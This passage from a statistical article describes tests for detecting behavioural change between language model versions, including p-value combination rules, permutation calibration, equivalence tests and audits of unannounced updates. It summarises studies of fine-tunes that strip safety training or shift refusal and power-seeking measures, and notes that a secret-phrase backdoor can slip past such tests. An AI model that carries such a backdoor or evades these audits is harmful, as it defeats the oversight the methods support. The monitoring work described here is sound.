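4. The median can be α/2 or less only if at least half of the p-values are.

For the example, the median rule gives 2 × 0.028 = 0.056. Cai and colleagues compare it with the Bonferroni rule, which a single favourable split can satisfy, whereas the median rule requires evidence from a substantial share of the splits.

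Meinshausen's quantile rule covers both cases. It divides the γ-quantile of the p-values by γ, a fraction that the tester fixes in advance. With γ = 0.5, this is twice the median. With five splits and γ = 0.2, it is the Bonferroni rule. In the example, the combined p-value is 0.05 for γ = 0.4 and 0.047 for γ = 0.6.

A tester who keeps the smallest of these results is using the same data to choose γ and to run the test. To correct for a search over all γ above a lower limit γ_min, Meinshausen and colleagues multiply the smallest result by 1 − log γ_min. With their usual limit of 0.05, the factor is almost 4, and the combined p-value in the example is 0.19. Hommel's rule, an older alternative, allows for a search over only the K possible ranks, so it multiplies by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For five splits, this factor is 2.28, and the combined p-value is 0.11.

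The original guarantee for the quantile rule is asymptotic (it becomes exact only as the sample grows) because it concerns regression, where the first half of the data has to select every variable that matters. A two-sample test has no such step, so the rules above control the false-alarm rate at any sample size if each split gives an exact p-value, for example from a permutation test on its test part. The combined p-value is only approximate if each split relies on a normal approximation, as Chen and Lei's rank-sum test does.

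### The Cauchy combination

The Cauchy combination converts each p-value to tan(π(½ − p)), averages the results to get C, and converts back:

p = ½ − arctan(C)/π.

Small p-values turn into large numbers, so they dominate the average. The five p-values become 7.9, 15.9, 26.5, 0.7 and 11.3. Their average is 12.5, which gives a combined p-value of 0.025.

If a p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the converted number has a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. An average of such numbers has the same distribution as a single one when they are all independent or all identical, so the rule is exact in those two extremes.

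Between the extremes, the Cauchy combination has a weaker guarantee than the earlier rules. *On the Universal Calibration of Heavy-tailed Combination Tests* (Chakraborty, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a broad class of dependence the false-alarm rate is at most alpha in the limit as alpha goes to zero. This guarantees nothing at the 5% level. In the example with x and 0.10 − x, the combined p-value is at most 0.05 in all of the 10% of datasets where both p-values are small, so the false-alarm rate is 10%.

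The rule can also be too conservative, because p-values near 1 become large negative numbers. A p-value of 0.99 becomes −31.8, which cancels the 31.8 from a p-value of 0.01. Replacing the 0.30 in the example with 0.99 raises the combined p-value from 0.025 to 0.053. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the harmonic mean of the p-values avoids this problem. It gives 0.025 for the original list and 0.026 after the replacement. In the same limit, its false-alarm rate equals alpha whether or not extreme p-values tend to occur together.

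Vovk and Wang multiply the harmonic mean of five p-values by 2.21 to get a combined p-value that is valid at every significance level. For the original list, this gives 0.056.

Researchers often use the Cauchy rule because the alternatives have too little power or take too long to compute. *MR-SPLIT*, a method for estimating causal effects from genetic data, uses it to combine repeated splits because another multi-split rule was overly conservative in simulations. Ouyang, Peng and colleagues (2026) use it in *Random Projection Tests via Cauchy Combination for Two-Sample Mean* to combine tests on random low-dimensional projections of the same data. They prove that, for normally distributed data, two projections rarely give extreme results together, which is the condition the Cauchy approximation needs. Their proof doesn't cover trained distinguishers, so a tester who uses the rule with them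 has to assume a similar condition or check the false-alarm rate by simulation.

### Using the order of the splits

Rules that allow any dependence between p-values have to protect against arrangements that repeated splitting may never produce. The p-values from repeated splits are exchangeable, but Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas (2024) prove in *Combining exchangeable p-values* that this doesn't allow a factor smaller than 2 for the mean or median. Randomly shuffling any set of p-values makes them exchangeable, and it doesn't change the result of a rule that ignores order. Such a rule is therefore valid for all p-values if it is valid for exchangeable ones.

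Rules that use the order of the p-values can give a smaller combined p-value. For exchangeable quantities, a stronger version of Markov's inequality bounds the chance that the running average ever reaches a given limit, and this bound equals the ordinary one for the final average. The tester can therefore double the smallest of the running means (the mean of the first p-value, the first two, the first three and so on). In the example, the running means are 0.04, 0.03, 0.024, 0.093 and 0.08, so the combined p-value is 0.048, compared with 0.16 from doubling the final mean.

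The same method works for the median if the tester takes the lower of the two middle values when the number of p-values is even. The running medians are 0.04, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.028, giving a combined p-value of 0.04.

These rules never give a larger p-value than the ones they replace. In one calculation by Gasparin and colleagues, with three p-values that were usually independent but sometimes identical, the ordinary median rule had 51% power and the ordered version 62%. The tester can also keep adding splits and stop at any time, including as soon as the result becomes significant, and the p-value remains valid.

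However, the order now affects the result. If the 0.30 had come first, the running means would have been 0.30, 0.17, 0.12, 0.093 and 0.08, and the combined p-value would again have been 0.16. An analyst who reorders the five p-values after seeing them is using them twice, once to choose the order and once to compute the result. Even without reordering, two analysts with different seeds can still get different results, because the first few splits count in many of the running means.

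The table gives the result of each rule for the five p-values, where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest. The rules in the first group control the false-alarm rate at any sample size if the p-value from each split is exact.

| Rule | Formula | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | K × smallest | 0.060 | Any dependence |
| Twice the mean | 2 × mean | 0.160 | Any dependence |
| Twice the median | 2 × median | 0.056 | Any dependence |
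| Quantile search from 0.05 | 3.996 × smallest (γ-quantile/γ) | 0.187 | Any dependence |
| Hommel | (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) × smallest (K/k)p₍ₖ₎ | 0.107 | Any dependence |
| Running mean | 2 × smallest running mean | 0.048 | Exchangeable p-values, order fixed |
| Running median | 2 × smallest running median | 0.040 | Exchangeable p-values, order fixed |
| Cauchy | ½ − arctan(C)/π | 0.025 | Approximate, for small alpha |
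| Harmonic mean | K/(sum of 1/p) | 0.025 | Approximate, for small alpha |

### Averaging the test statistics

The rules above need only the p-values. A tester who still has the data can instead average the test statistics and work out a threshold for the average. Guo and Shah's model shows how much power this can recover. If the statistics from L splits are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them also has a normal distribution, their average has variance 1/L + ρ(L − 1)/L. With an exact threshold at the 5% level,

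power = Φ(μ / √(1/L + ρ(L − 1)/L) − 1.645).

A single split with 55% power has μ = 1.758. If ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation of the average falls toward √0.5, or 0.707, as the number of splits grows. The power approaches Φ(1.758/0.707 − 1.645) = Φ(0.842), or 80%.

This is also the power of the full-sample test in the earlier comparison. Averaging Kim and Ramdas's statistic over many splits gives every pair of prompts the same weight, as the full-sample statistic does. Five splits already give 73% power, and 20 give 78%. Averaging helps less when the splits agree more closely. With ρ = 0.8, even an unlimited number of splits raises the power only to 63%.

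Averaging also makes the test's conclusion more reproducible. In the same example, the chance that two analysts disagree falls from 33% to 15% when each uses five splits, 7% with 20 and 2% with 200.

All of this depends on having the right threshold. The next table compares several methods when ρ is 0.5 and the statistics are jointly normal. The number of splits is large unless the table specifies it.

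| Method | Power | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One split | 55% | 5% |
| Average, exact threshold (1.163) | 80% | 5% |
| Average, ordinary threshold (1.645) | 56% | 1.0% |
| Average, doubled threshold (3.290) | 1.5% | below 0.001% |
| Bonferroni, 20 splits | 63% | 3.3% |
| Twice the median | 39% | 0.3% |
| Twice the mean | 18% | 0.03% |

Guo and Shah's conservative rule doubles the threshold and is valid for any dependence between the statistics. In this example it almost never rejects, because the average would have to exceed its expected value by more than two standard deviations. Using twice the median or twice the mean of the p-values also gives less power than a single split here. Guo and Shah found that a single split sometimes had more power than these rules in several of their applications.

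### Why the ordinary threshold is not safe

Guo and Shah prove that averaging the statistics can double the false-alarm rate at the ordinary threshold of 1.645, even when the statistics are exchangeable. This can happen even though the average has a smaller variance than a single statistic and the threshold appears conservative in the table.

As an artificial example, suppose that the versions are identical. Suppose also that in 10% of datasets, every split gives a statistic from the top tenth of the standard normal distribution, and in the other 90%, every split gives one from the lower nine tenths. The statistic from any single split still has a standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. But the mean of the top tenth is 1.755, so in 10% of datasets the average over many splits is close to 1.755 and exceeds the threshold.

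Estimating ρ from the data and using the exact threshold from the normal model fails if the statistics are not jointly normal, even if each one is normal on its own. Guo and Shah simulated the average statistic over 200 splits for data with three features, and its distribution was clearly not normal.

The case of a single feature can be worked out directly. Let z be the standardised difference between the versions in the full sample. As in the earlier example with answer length, training only decides which version should score higher. In large samples, the average over all even splits is

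S = [z(2Φ(z) − 1) − 2φ(z)]/√2,

where φ is the standard normal density. S is never below −0.56 but can be arbitrarily large, so its distribution is far from symmetric.

The correlation between splits is 0.35 in this case. A tester who knows this and assumes joint normality sets the threshold at 1.645 × √0.35 = 0.97, which gives a false-alarm rate of almost 9%. The correct threshold is 1.23. S exceeds it exactly when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so the repeated split test is then the same as the ordinary two-sided test on all the data.

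### Rank-transformed subsampling

Guo and Shah's method uses smaller samples of the same data to estimate the dependence between splits. Suppose a tester has both versions' answers to 1,000 prompts and averages the statistics from 20 even splits.

1. Compute the average of the 20 statistics on all 1,000 prompts.
2. Choose a subsample size m. Guo and Shah use n divided by its natural logarithm, which is 144 for n = 1,000.
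3. Shuffle the prompts and cut them into six separate subsamples of 144, keeping both answers with each prompt. Do this 100 times to get 600 subsamples.
4. Run all 20 splits on each subsample. This gives a table with 600 rows and 20 columns.
5. Rank all 12,000 numbers together, and replace the number with rank r by the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability (r − ½)/12,000.
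6. Average each row. The 95th percentile of the 600 averages is the threshold for the average from step 1.

Step 5 is the rank transform. Without it, a real difference between the versions would raise the statistics in both the subsamples and the full sample, and the threshold would be too high. The transform removes this shift but keeps the pattern of which results tend to be high together.

For example, suppose two subsamples with two splits each give 1.9 and 1.2 in the first row and 0.4 and 0.7 in the second. The ranks are 4, 3, 1 and 2, and the transformed values are 1.15, 0.32, −1.15 and −0.32. The row averages change from 1.55 and 0.55 to 0.73 and −0.73. They are now centred on zero, as they should be if there is no difference, and the first row's average is still higher.

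The false-alarm rate approaches 5% as the samples grow, provided that each single-split statistic has a known distribution under the null hypothesis and the distribution of the average converges to a limit, which doesn't have to be normal. Under further conditions, Guo and Shah prove that the test is as powerful in large samples as one with the exact threshold. Gasparin and colleagues expect the test to be more powerful than their own rules when its assumptions hold, because it estimates the dependence between splits instead of allowing for the worst case.

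The method also lets the tester choose how to combine results from the splits. The average works best if most splits show some evidence, and the maximum works best if only a few do. The tester can compute both, keep the stronger result, and use the same subsamples to correct for having chosen it.

In the example, the subsamples require training 12,000 distinguishers. Each one trains quickly because it uses only 72 prompts, but the method works only if the dependence between splits is similar with 144 prompts and with 1,000. This may not be true for a large neural network that learns nothing useful from 72 prompts.

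The rank transform also relies on each single statistic being normally distributed. The tester can use the result from each fold as a separate statistic, since each fold on its own is an ordinary split test. Using averages over all five folds would be wrong because, as the previous section explained, they may not have a standard normal distribution when the versions are identical.

### Permuting the labels and repeating everything

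A permutation test can calibrate the whole procedure without estimating any dependence.

1. Run the full procedure, for example 20 random partitions into five folds, and average all the results.
2. Randomly swap the version labels within prompts, or shuffle them across all answers if the two versions answered different prompts.
3. Repeat the full procedure on the relabelled data. This includes drawing new partitions and training every distinguisher again.
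4. Do steps 2 and 3 a total of 199 times.
5. Count how many of the 199 results are at least as large as the original one, add 1, and divide by 200.

If the versions are identical, the original result and the 199 others are exchangeable, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5% at any sample size. This bound holds even if the distinguisher is unstable or the averages are far from normal. Any double counting between folds also occurs in the relabelled runs, so it raises the threshold by the right amount.

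The disadvantage is the amount of computation. With 20 partitions of five folds each, the original run and 199 relabelled runs require training 200 × 20 × 5 = 20,000 distinguishers. On one processor, this takes about half an hour if each distinguisher trains in a tenth of a second, as a small logistic regression might, but about 139 days if each takes ten minutes. The tester can shorten this by dividing the work between machines.

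Reducing the number of partitions from 20 to five cuts the total to 5,000 distinguishers. The result is still valid but depends more on the seed. In Guo and Shah's model with even splits, the same reduction lowers the power from 78% to 73%.

The permutations are also random, so they add a little variation to the p-value. If the p-value from all possible relabellings is 0.05, an estimate from 199 of them has a standard error of about 0.015. Using 1,999 permutations would reduce the standard error to about 0.005 but require ten times as much computation.

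### Repeated cross-fitting

Repeated cross-fitting averages over several random partitions of the data into folds. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) compares it with a single split and with one round of cross-fitting, for the related problem of training a model and measuring its accuracy on the same data. Repeating the cross-fitting keeps its gain in usable data and makes the result less dependent on the random seed.

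Fava proves that the average has a normal distribution in large samples if the trained model settles on some limit, however slowly, whereas the theorem that Chen and Lei use requires a particular rate of stability. One application used data from Ghana to predict which households would be below the poverty line 13 years later. Repeated cross-fitting was better than earlier methods at detecting that the predictions had any value, and in some cases only it found a statistically significant result.

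The theorem is less useful when the two model versions may be identical, because the distinguisher may then never settle on a limit, as the previous section explained. It may also settle on a constant score. Fava warns that ordinary confidence intervals can then be too narrow, and that they can also be too narrow when comparing the performance of two models. For performance comparisons, Fava develops a separate method that accounts for the dependence between splits.

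To test whether there is any difference at all, the tester can keep the average from repeated cross-fitting and get its p-value by permutation.

### How many splits are enough

Computing time usually limits the number of splits. *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner* reports that large applications typically use three to ten. Ritzwoller and Romano instead let the data determine the number. The tester chooses the largest acceptable difference between two runs on the same data and the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The procedure adds random splits one after another, estimates how much the average still varies from run to run, and stops when this variation is small enough.

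A rough calculation shows how many splits this takes. If the statistics from different splits of one dataset have standard deviation s, the difference between two averages of L splits has standard deviation s√(2/L). To keep the difference below a bound b with 95% probability, the tester needs

L = 2(1.96 s/b)².

In the example with ρ = 0.5, s is 0.707. Two analysts need about 96 splits each with a bound of 0.2 and about 384 each with a bound of 0.1, because halving the bound quadruples the number needed. Ritzwoller and Romano also find that the computation required depends strongly on the bound but little on the number of folds. The stated error rate, however, becomes less accurate with more folds.

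The rule controls only the variation from the seed, so the tester still needs a valid threshold. Two analysts who follow the rule but use the same incorrect threshold will usually agree, including when both report a false alarm.

Two analysts with the same data can also reach different verdicts under a fixed bound on the average if the result is close to the threshold. Fava addresses this by measuring how reproducible the p-value itself is for a given number of repetitions. A tester who has run 20 rounds of cross-fitting can use this measure to judge whether another analyst would probably reach the same conclusion, and so whether to run more rounds.

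## Statistical difference and a change that matters

The null hypothesis in the tests so far is that both versions have exactly the same output distribution. A common objection is that this is almost never true after an update, so a developer learns little by rejecting it. The argument has three steps:

1. Almost any retraining changes the probability of at least one output.
2. A consistent test is one whose power against any fixed difference approaches 100% as the sample grows. With enough answers, it will detect the change, however small.
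3. The developer could therefore have predicted the rejection without running the test, so the rejection alone doesn't show that the change matters.

An update that changes a model's weights almost certainly changes the distribution of its outputs, if only slightly. With enough answers, a test will detect the change if its statistic is sensitive to that kind of change, though collecting enough answers may be impractical. Large samples therefore make trivial differences statistically significant. Suppose an update raises the share of answers that begin with "Sure" from 50% to 51%. With 1,000 answers per version, a test of this share has about 7% power. With 200,000 per version, it almost always rejects, typically with a p-value below 10⁻⁹. The change is the same size in both cases, so a tiny p-value does not show that a change is large.

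*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, tested 12 models on 900 puzzles that exist in both languages. Paired tests found a difference in accuracy between the languages for four of the models. None of these differences was above 4.8 percentage points, which is within the 10-point margin the researchers had allowed. They called the results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

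The objection is weaker when nobody was supposed to change the model. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a regulator who has certified a model and can then access it only through an API. The null hypothesis is exactly true as long as the provider keeps the certified version in service, so a rejection is evidence of an unannounced update. Even if the update is harmless, the regulator can no longer assume that the original evaluations apply.

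For an announced update, the tester can widen the null hypothesis to include small differences.

### A null hypothesis with a tolerance

Chen and Lei use the tolerant null hypothesis

H₀: ρ(P, Q) < δ, where ρ(P, Q) = AUC(L) − ½.

Here δ is the tolerance and L is the likelihood ratio. No other distinguisher ranks answers better than L, so ρ is the best achievable AUC minus ½. ρ is 0 if the versions are identical and ½ if they have no outputs in common.

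Suppose the old version mentions an obstacle in 90% of its reports and the new one in 80%, and nothing else has changed. The best distinguisher gives a higher score to reports that omit the obstacle. In a random pair of one old and one new report, the probability that only the new one omits it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The two tie with probability 0.74, and breaking ties at random favours the new report half the time. The AUC is 0.18 + 0.37 = 0.55, so ρ is 0.05, half of the 10-point change in omissions.

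The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to any set of prompt-and-answer pairs. In the example it is 0.1. In general,

TV/2 ≤ ρ ≤ TV.

- For the lower bound, take the set of pairs that are more probable under the new version. The two versions' probabilities for this set differ by TV. A distinguisher that only checks whether an answer belongs to the set has an AUC of ½ + TV/2, by the same calculation as in the example, and the best distinguisher does at least as well.
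- For the upper bound, imagine that both answers in a comparison come from the old version. Each is then equally likely to outrank the other. Drawing one of them from the new version instead changes the probability of any event by at most TV, so the AUC can't exceed ½ + TV.

(Chen and Lei give the factors as ¼ and ½, which fit a definition of TV that runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.)

These bounds help the tester choose δ. For example, if ρ is below 0.025, TV is below 0.05, so the share of answers with any given yes-or-no property has changed by less than 5 percentage points.

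ρ measures how easy it is to tell the versions apart, which may have little to do with harm. If the new version starts every answer with "Sure" and the old one never did, ρ is ½, the maximum. If the new version instead gives dangerous instructions in one answer out of 200 and is otherwise unchanged, ρ is only 0.0025. No single tolerance accepts the harmless change and rejects the dangerous one. The tester can instead score each answer for the behaviour of concern and compare the scores, but the test will then miss changes in anything else.

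### A lower bound on the difference

With a tolerance, the cross-fitted rank-sum test rejects at the 5% level when √n(T − ½ − δ)/σ̂ is above 1.645. Solving for δ gives the range of tolerances that the test rejects, which is everything below

δ_min = T − ½ − 1.645 σ̂/√n,

or zero if this is negative. In large samples, δ_min is a 95% lower confidence bound for ρ. The tester doesn't have to choose a tolerance in advance, because in at least 95% of samples ρ is no smaller than δ_min and all of these rejections are correct together.

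In the earlier five-fold example, T was 0.54 and its standard error was 0.0129, so δ_min is 0.04 − 0.021 = 0.019. Since TV is at least as large as ρ, the two versions assign some set of outputs probabilities that differ by at least 1.9 percentage points. If double counting between folds makes the true standard error √2 times as large, the bound falls to 0.010.

Chen and Lei used δ_min to compare handwritten-digit classifiers. A random forest and an XGBoost model both had 95% accuracy, but δ_min was 0.12 for the random forest and 0.014 for XGBoost. They concluded that XGBoost fits the data better. The result shows that the random forest's labels differ from the real ones by at least 0.12, but it sets no upper limit on the difference for XGBoost. The distinguisher was also an XGBoost model, so it may have missed the same patterns as the classifier it was checking.

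A learned distinguisher can bound ρ only from below, because its AUC is never higher than the likelihood ratio's and may be much lower. In the earlier example of a version that contradicts itself by writing "safe, toxic" and "unsafe, harmless", the two versions share no outputs, so ρ is ½. But a distinguisher that sums a separate score for each word has an AUC of exactly ½, whatever the scores, and δ_min will be zero about 95% of the time.

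Chen and Lei's earlier bound on this shortfall implies that the test can reject any tolerance below ρ − 2r in large samples, where r is the distinguisher's average error in estimating the likelihood ratio. But the tester can't use their bound to get an upper bound, because calculating r requires the true likelihood ratio.

### Testing for equivalence

A test that doesn't reject is weak evidence that the versions are close, because the distinguisher may have missed a difference or the sample may have been too small.

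An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses, so the null hypothesis is that the versions differ by at least a margin m. Rejecting it supports the claim that they differ by less than m. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), each at the 5% level. One tests whether the difference is above −m, and the other tests whether it is below m. Both reject exactly when a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m.

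Suppose both versions write reports on the same 1,000 tasks. In 40 cases only the old version mentions the obstacle, and in 35 only the new one does. The mention rate falls by 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.87 points, so the 90% interval runs from −1.9 to +0.9. This shows equivalence within 2 points but not within 1 point.

The equivalence margin has to come from outside the data. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points to test whether eight models with similar scores are equivalent. It justifies this margin by the gap of 30 to 48 points between these models and the next group, and repeats the tests with margins of 3 and 7 points.

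Developers often claim equivalence without testing for it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None of the sources stated a margin in advance or released the individual answers for the tasks behind the claim. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons from public evaluation records. The share of questions whose answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right.

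In one of Singh's own experiments, two methods of compressing Qwen2.5-7B gave accuracies only 0.58 points apart on 1,000 maths problems, although the two models' results differed on 17.7% of the problems. To show equivalence within a margin m, Singh calculates the required number of problems as

n = p(1.645 + 0.842)²/m²,

where p is the share of problems on which exactly one model is right. For a margin of 2 points, this gives 2,730. Singh describes this as the number needed for 80% power when the true difference is zero, but at that size each of the two one-sided tests has 80% power, and the chance that both reject is only 60%. For 80% power overall, 1.282 has to replace 0.842, and the number rises to about 3,780. Halving the margin would quadruple it.

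The required sample size depends on how often the models disagree, and harder questions don't always produce more disagreement. By Singh's formula, testing a typical compressed model takes 2,164 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, but only 749 from GPQA, a harder science benchmark, because compression changes the result on fewer GPQA questions.

Two versions can be equivalent in one rate and still differ in other ways. Showing that they are equivalent in every respect would require an upper bound on ρ, and samples of free text can't provide a useful one without further assumptions. Suppose each version has a million equally likely answers, all of them unrelated strings. With 100 answers from each version, there is at least a 98% chance that no string appears twice, whether the versions share all their answers or none. The tester therefore usually can't distinguish the two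 cases, although ρ is 0 in the first and ½ in the second. An equivalence test needs a quantity that the tester can bound from both sides, such as a rate, an average score or MMD with a fixed kernel.

### A tolerance for one behaviour

Richter and colleagues apply a tolerance ε to a single behaviour, such as toxicity. A scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, and the test compares the distributions of the old and new versions' scores. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions is at most ε. This distance is the largest difference that any neural network from a fixed class can produce between its average output on the old scores and its average output on the new ones. The network's outputs must stay between −q and q, for some q below ½.

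The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis, starting with a stake of 1.

1. Have both versions answer a new prompt, and compute the scores b for the old answer and b′ for the new one.
2. Multiply the stake by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε, where φ is a network trained on earlier prompts only.
3. Reject the null hypothesis if the stake has reached 20.
4. Otherwise, add the new scores to the training data, retrain φ and continue.

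If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of the multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so the stake isn't expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The tester can therefore check the result after every prompt and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. After the first prompt, each answer is used first for testing and then for training, so no network scores an answer it has already trained on.

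To test the method without a tolerance, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training and scored their answers with an automatic toxicity rater. For Llama-3 8B Instruct, the test detected even the least changed copies almost 80% of the time with up to 2,000 prompts. When they compared each model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

They chose the tolerance by measuring the effect of a change they considered acceptable. For toxicity, this was a change in Llama-3's sampling settings, which produced a distance of 0.0038. They then fine-tuned five copies of the model, each on a different group of tasks unrelated to toxicity. With this tolerance and 4,000 samples, the test detected all five copies in every run. The copy trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was more toxic than a model that its developers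 had trained to refuse less.

For translation, the same researchers set the tolerance to the distance between Llama-3 with a simple prompt and Llama-3 with worked examples in the prompt. The test detected a switch to Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. Aya translated much better than Llama-3, so a change that exceeds the tolerance can be an improvement.

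The method needs a good scoring function, which is hard to build for behaviours such as deception. It can also miss isolated changes, such as a backdoor that alters the model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

### Describing what changed

A developer who doesn't know which behaviour to score can use a language model to look for differences. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) combines this search with a form of sample splitting.

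1. Group prompts by topic, and have both models answer all of them.
2. Divide the prompts in each group into a construction set and a validation set.
3. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from the construction set, and ask it to describe in words how the two models differ.
4. Give this description to another language model, along with single answers from the validation set. Without knowing which model wrote an answer, it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other.
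5. Use a rank test to check whether these ratings separate the two models.

The description serves as the distinguisher, with the advantage that people can read it. With one description per group, there may be more than 100 tests, so Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted descriptions that are false alarms, to 5%. With m tests, it sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.20, it accepts the first three. The Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, would accept only the first.

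To check the method against known answers, the researchers instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction, using only prompts about other personas. In every run, at least one accepted description matched the hidden persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced a match. Almost all the other groups also produced accepted descriptions, which mostly named related but less specific traits. A description can therefore pass the test without being the best account of the change.

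Pope and colleagues then compared three open models with modified versions. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs. The Persona prompts concern personality and values, the BOLD prompts are designed to bring out stereotypes, and the TruthfulQA prompts ask about common misconceptions.

| Modification | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
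| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The ten edits affected far more than the facts they changed. The edited model often digressed into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional benchmark that compares only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change. The model made to forget Harry Potter more often left BOLD prompts unfinished or got facts wrong, but the effect was small, with an average AUC of 0.59.

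Each description cost about 9 cents to generate and test. Many combine several claims, and one accurate claim may be enough for the whole description to pass. The method also depends on the prompts and can miss rare failures.

### Control fine-tunes

Even a clear description of a change doesn't identify its cause. Fine-tuning on any data can alter a model's behaviour, so comparing a fine-tuned model with the original doesn't isolate the effect of the data's content. Comparing it with a control model, fine-tuned with the same settings and amount of data but on harmless content, does isolate that effect.

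Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on incorrect medical advice and a placebo version on correct advice. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the original model recommended urgent care 29% of the time. The 95% interval for the change in this rate was −29.0 to −8.6 percentage points after the harmful fine-tune and −4.3 to +18.3 for the placebo.

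The two intervals don't overlap, so the content of the advice made a difference. The placebo's change was not significant, but its interval is too wide to rule out an effect. Ciaperoni and colleagues treat changes above 10 points as relevant, and correct advice could have raised the rate by more than that. The interval for the harmful fine-tune also includes drops slightly smaller than 10 points, so the evidence that the drop exceeds 10 points is weaker than the evidence that there was a drop.

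In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. Each training set had 6,000 medical questions with answers, and the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The 0% fine-tune was the control.

Fine-tuning on correct advice alone, the control, lowered Llama's rate of refusing harmful requests by 19 points and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off. Comparing the models trained on harmful answers only with the original models would have made this part of the change look like an effect of the harmful answers. The same problem arose in measurements of Qwen's internal activations, where training on correct advice moved a measure meant to track power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it.

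### Measuring drift with and without reasoning

Kaplan's main measure was the share of answers in which a model declined resources or influence that it didn't need. In a preliminary run, the fully harmful fine-tune had lowered this share by about 18 points, while an overall score for seven kinds of behaviour had barely moved. Because that run had guided the choice of behaviour, Kaplan wrote 30 new questions for the main experiments, each in six wordings. Kaplan calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, since answers to different wordings of one question are not independent.

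To measure noise, Kaplan had every model answer all the questions twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected when nothing has changed. The language model that classified the answers accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and most of the rest came from the randomness of the tested models. Using more questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better classifier. With 30 questions, the smallest drift the test could detect with 80% power was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama.

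The table shows the change in percentage points compared with the control. Kaplan did not train Llama on the 25% and 50% sets.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the 75% fine-tune looked almost the same as the control. The 90% interval for the difference was within 3 points of zero, which would satisfy an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. However, Kaplan did not fix that margin before the measurements, and the interval does not account for differences between servers of up to about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the desired answer 30 points less often than the control.

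In a separate experiment with the 75% fine-tune, even a short period of reasoning, at most 256 tokens, reduced the measured drift from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to reduce the drift, though by less. A ceiling may explain part of the effect, because reasoning raised the control's share of desired answers to about 97% and left little room for differences. Kaplan argues that a ceiling can't explain a gap as large as 30 points. Whatever the cause, a customer who turns reasoning off to save money can't rely on an equivalence test that the developer ran with reasoning on.

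## How much power an evaluation budget buys

An evaluation budget pays for prompts, answers and judgements of those answers. The smallest change a tester can detect depends on how they divide the money among these three and how much of the data they use to find out what to measure.

### The prompt as the unit of splitting

A tester who runs 200 prompts ten times each on both versions gets 2,000 answers per version, but those answers are not all independent. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other because a difficult or sensitive prompt is difficult or sensitive every time.

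All answers to a prompt must stay in the same fold. Suppose two identical versions each answer a different set of 100 prompts, ten times per prompt, and the tester splits the answers randomly into five folds. If one of the old version's prompts is about Norwegian tax law, the distinguisher trains on about eight answers on that subject, all from the old version. It therefore assigns the other two to the old version. The same happens with most other prompts, so the distinguisher appears to tell the identical versions apart.

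Even when both versions answer the same prompts, the distinguisher can learn quirks of individual prompts, so how well it does on further answers to those prompts is a poor predictor of how well it would do on new prompts. Pope and colleagues prevent this leakage by keeping all answers to a prompt in the same part of the data.

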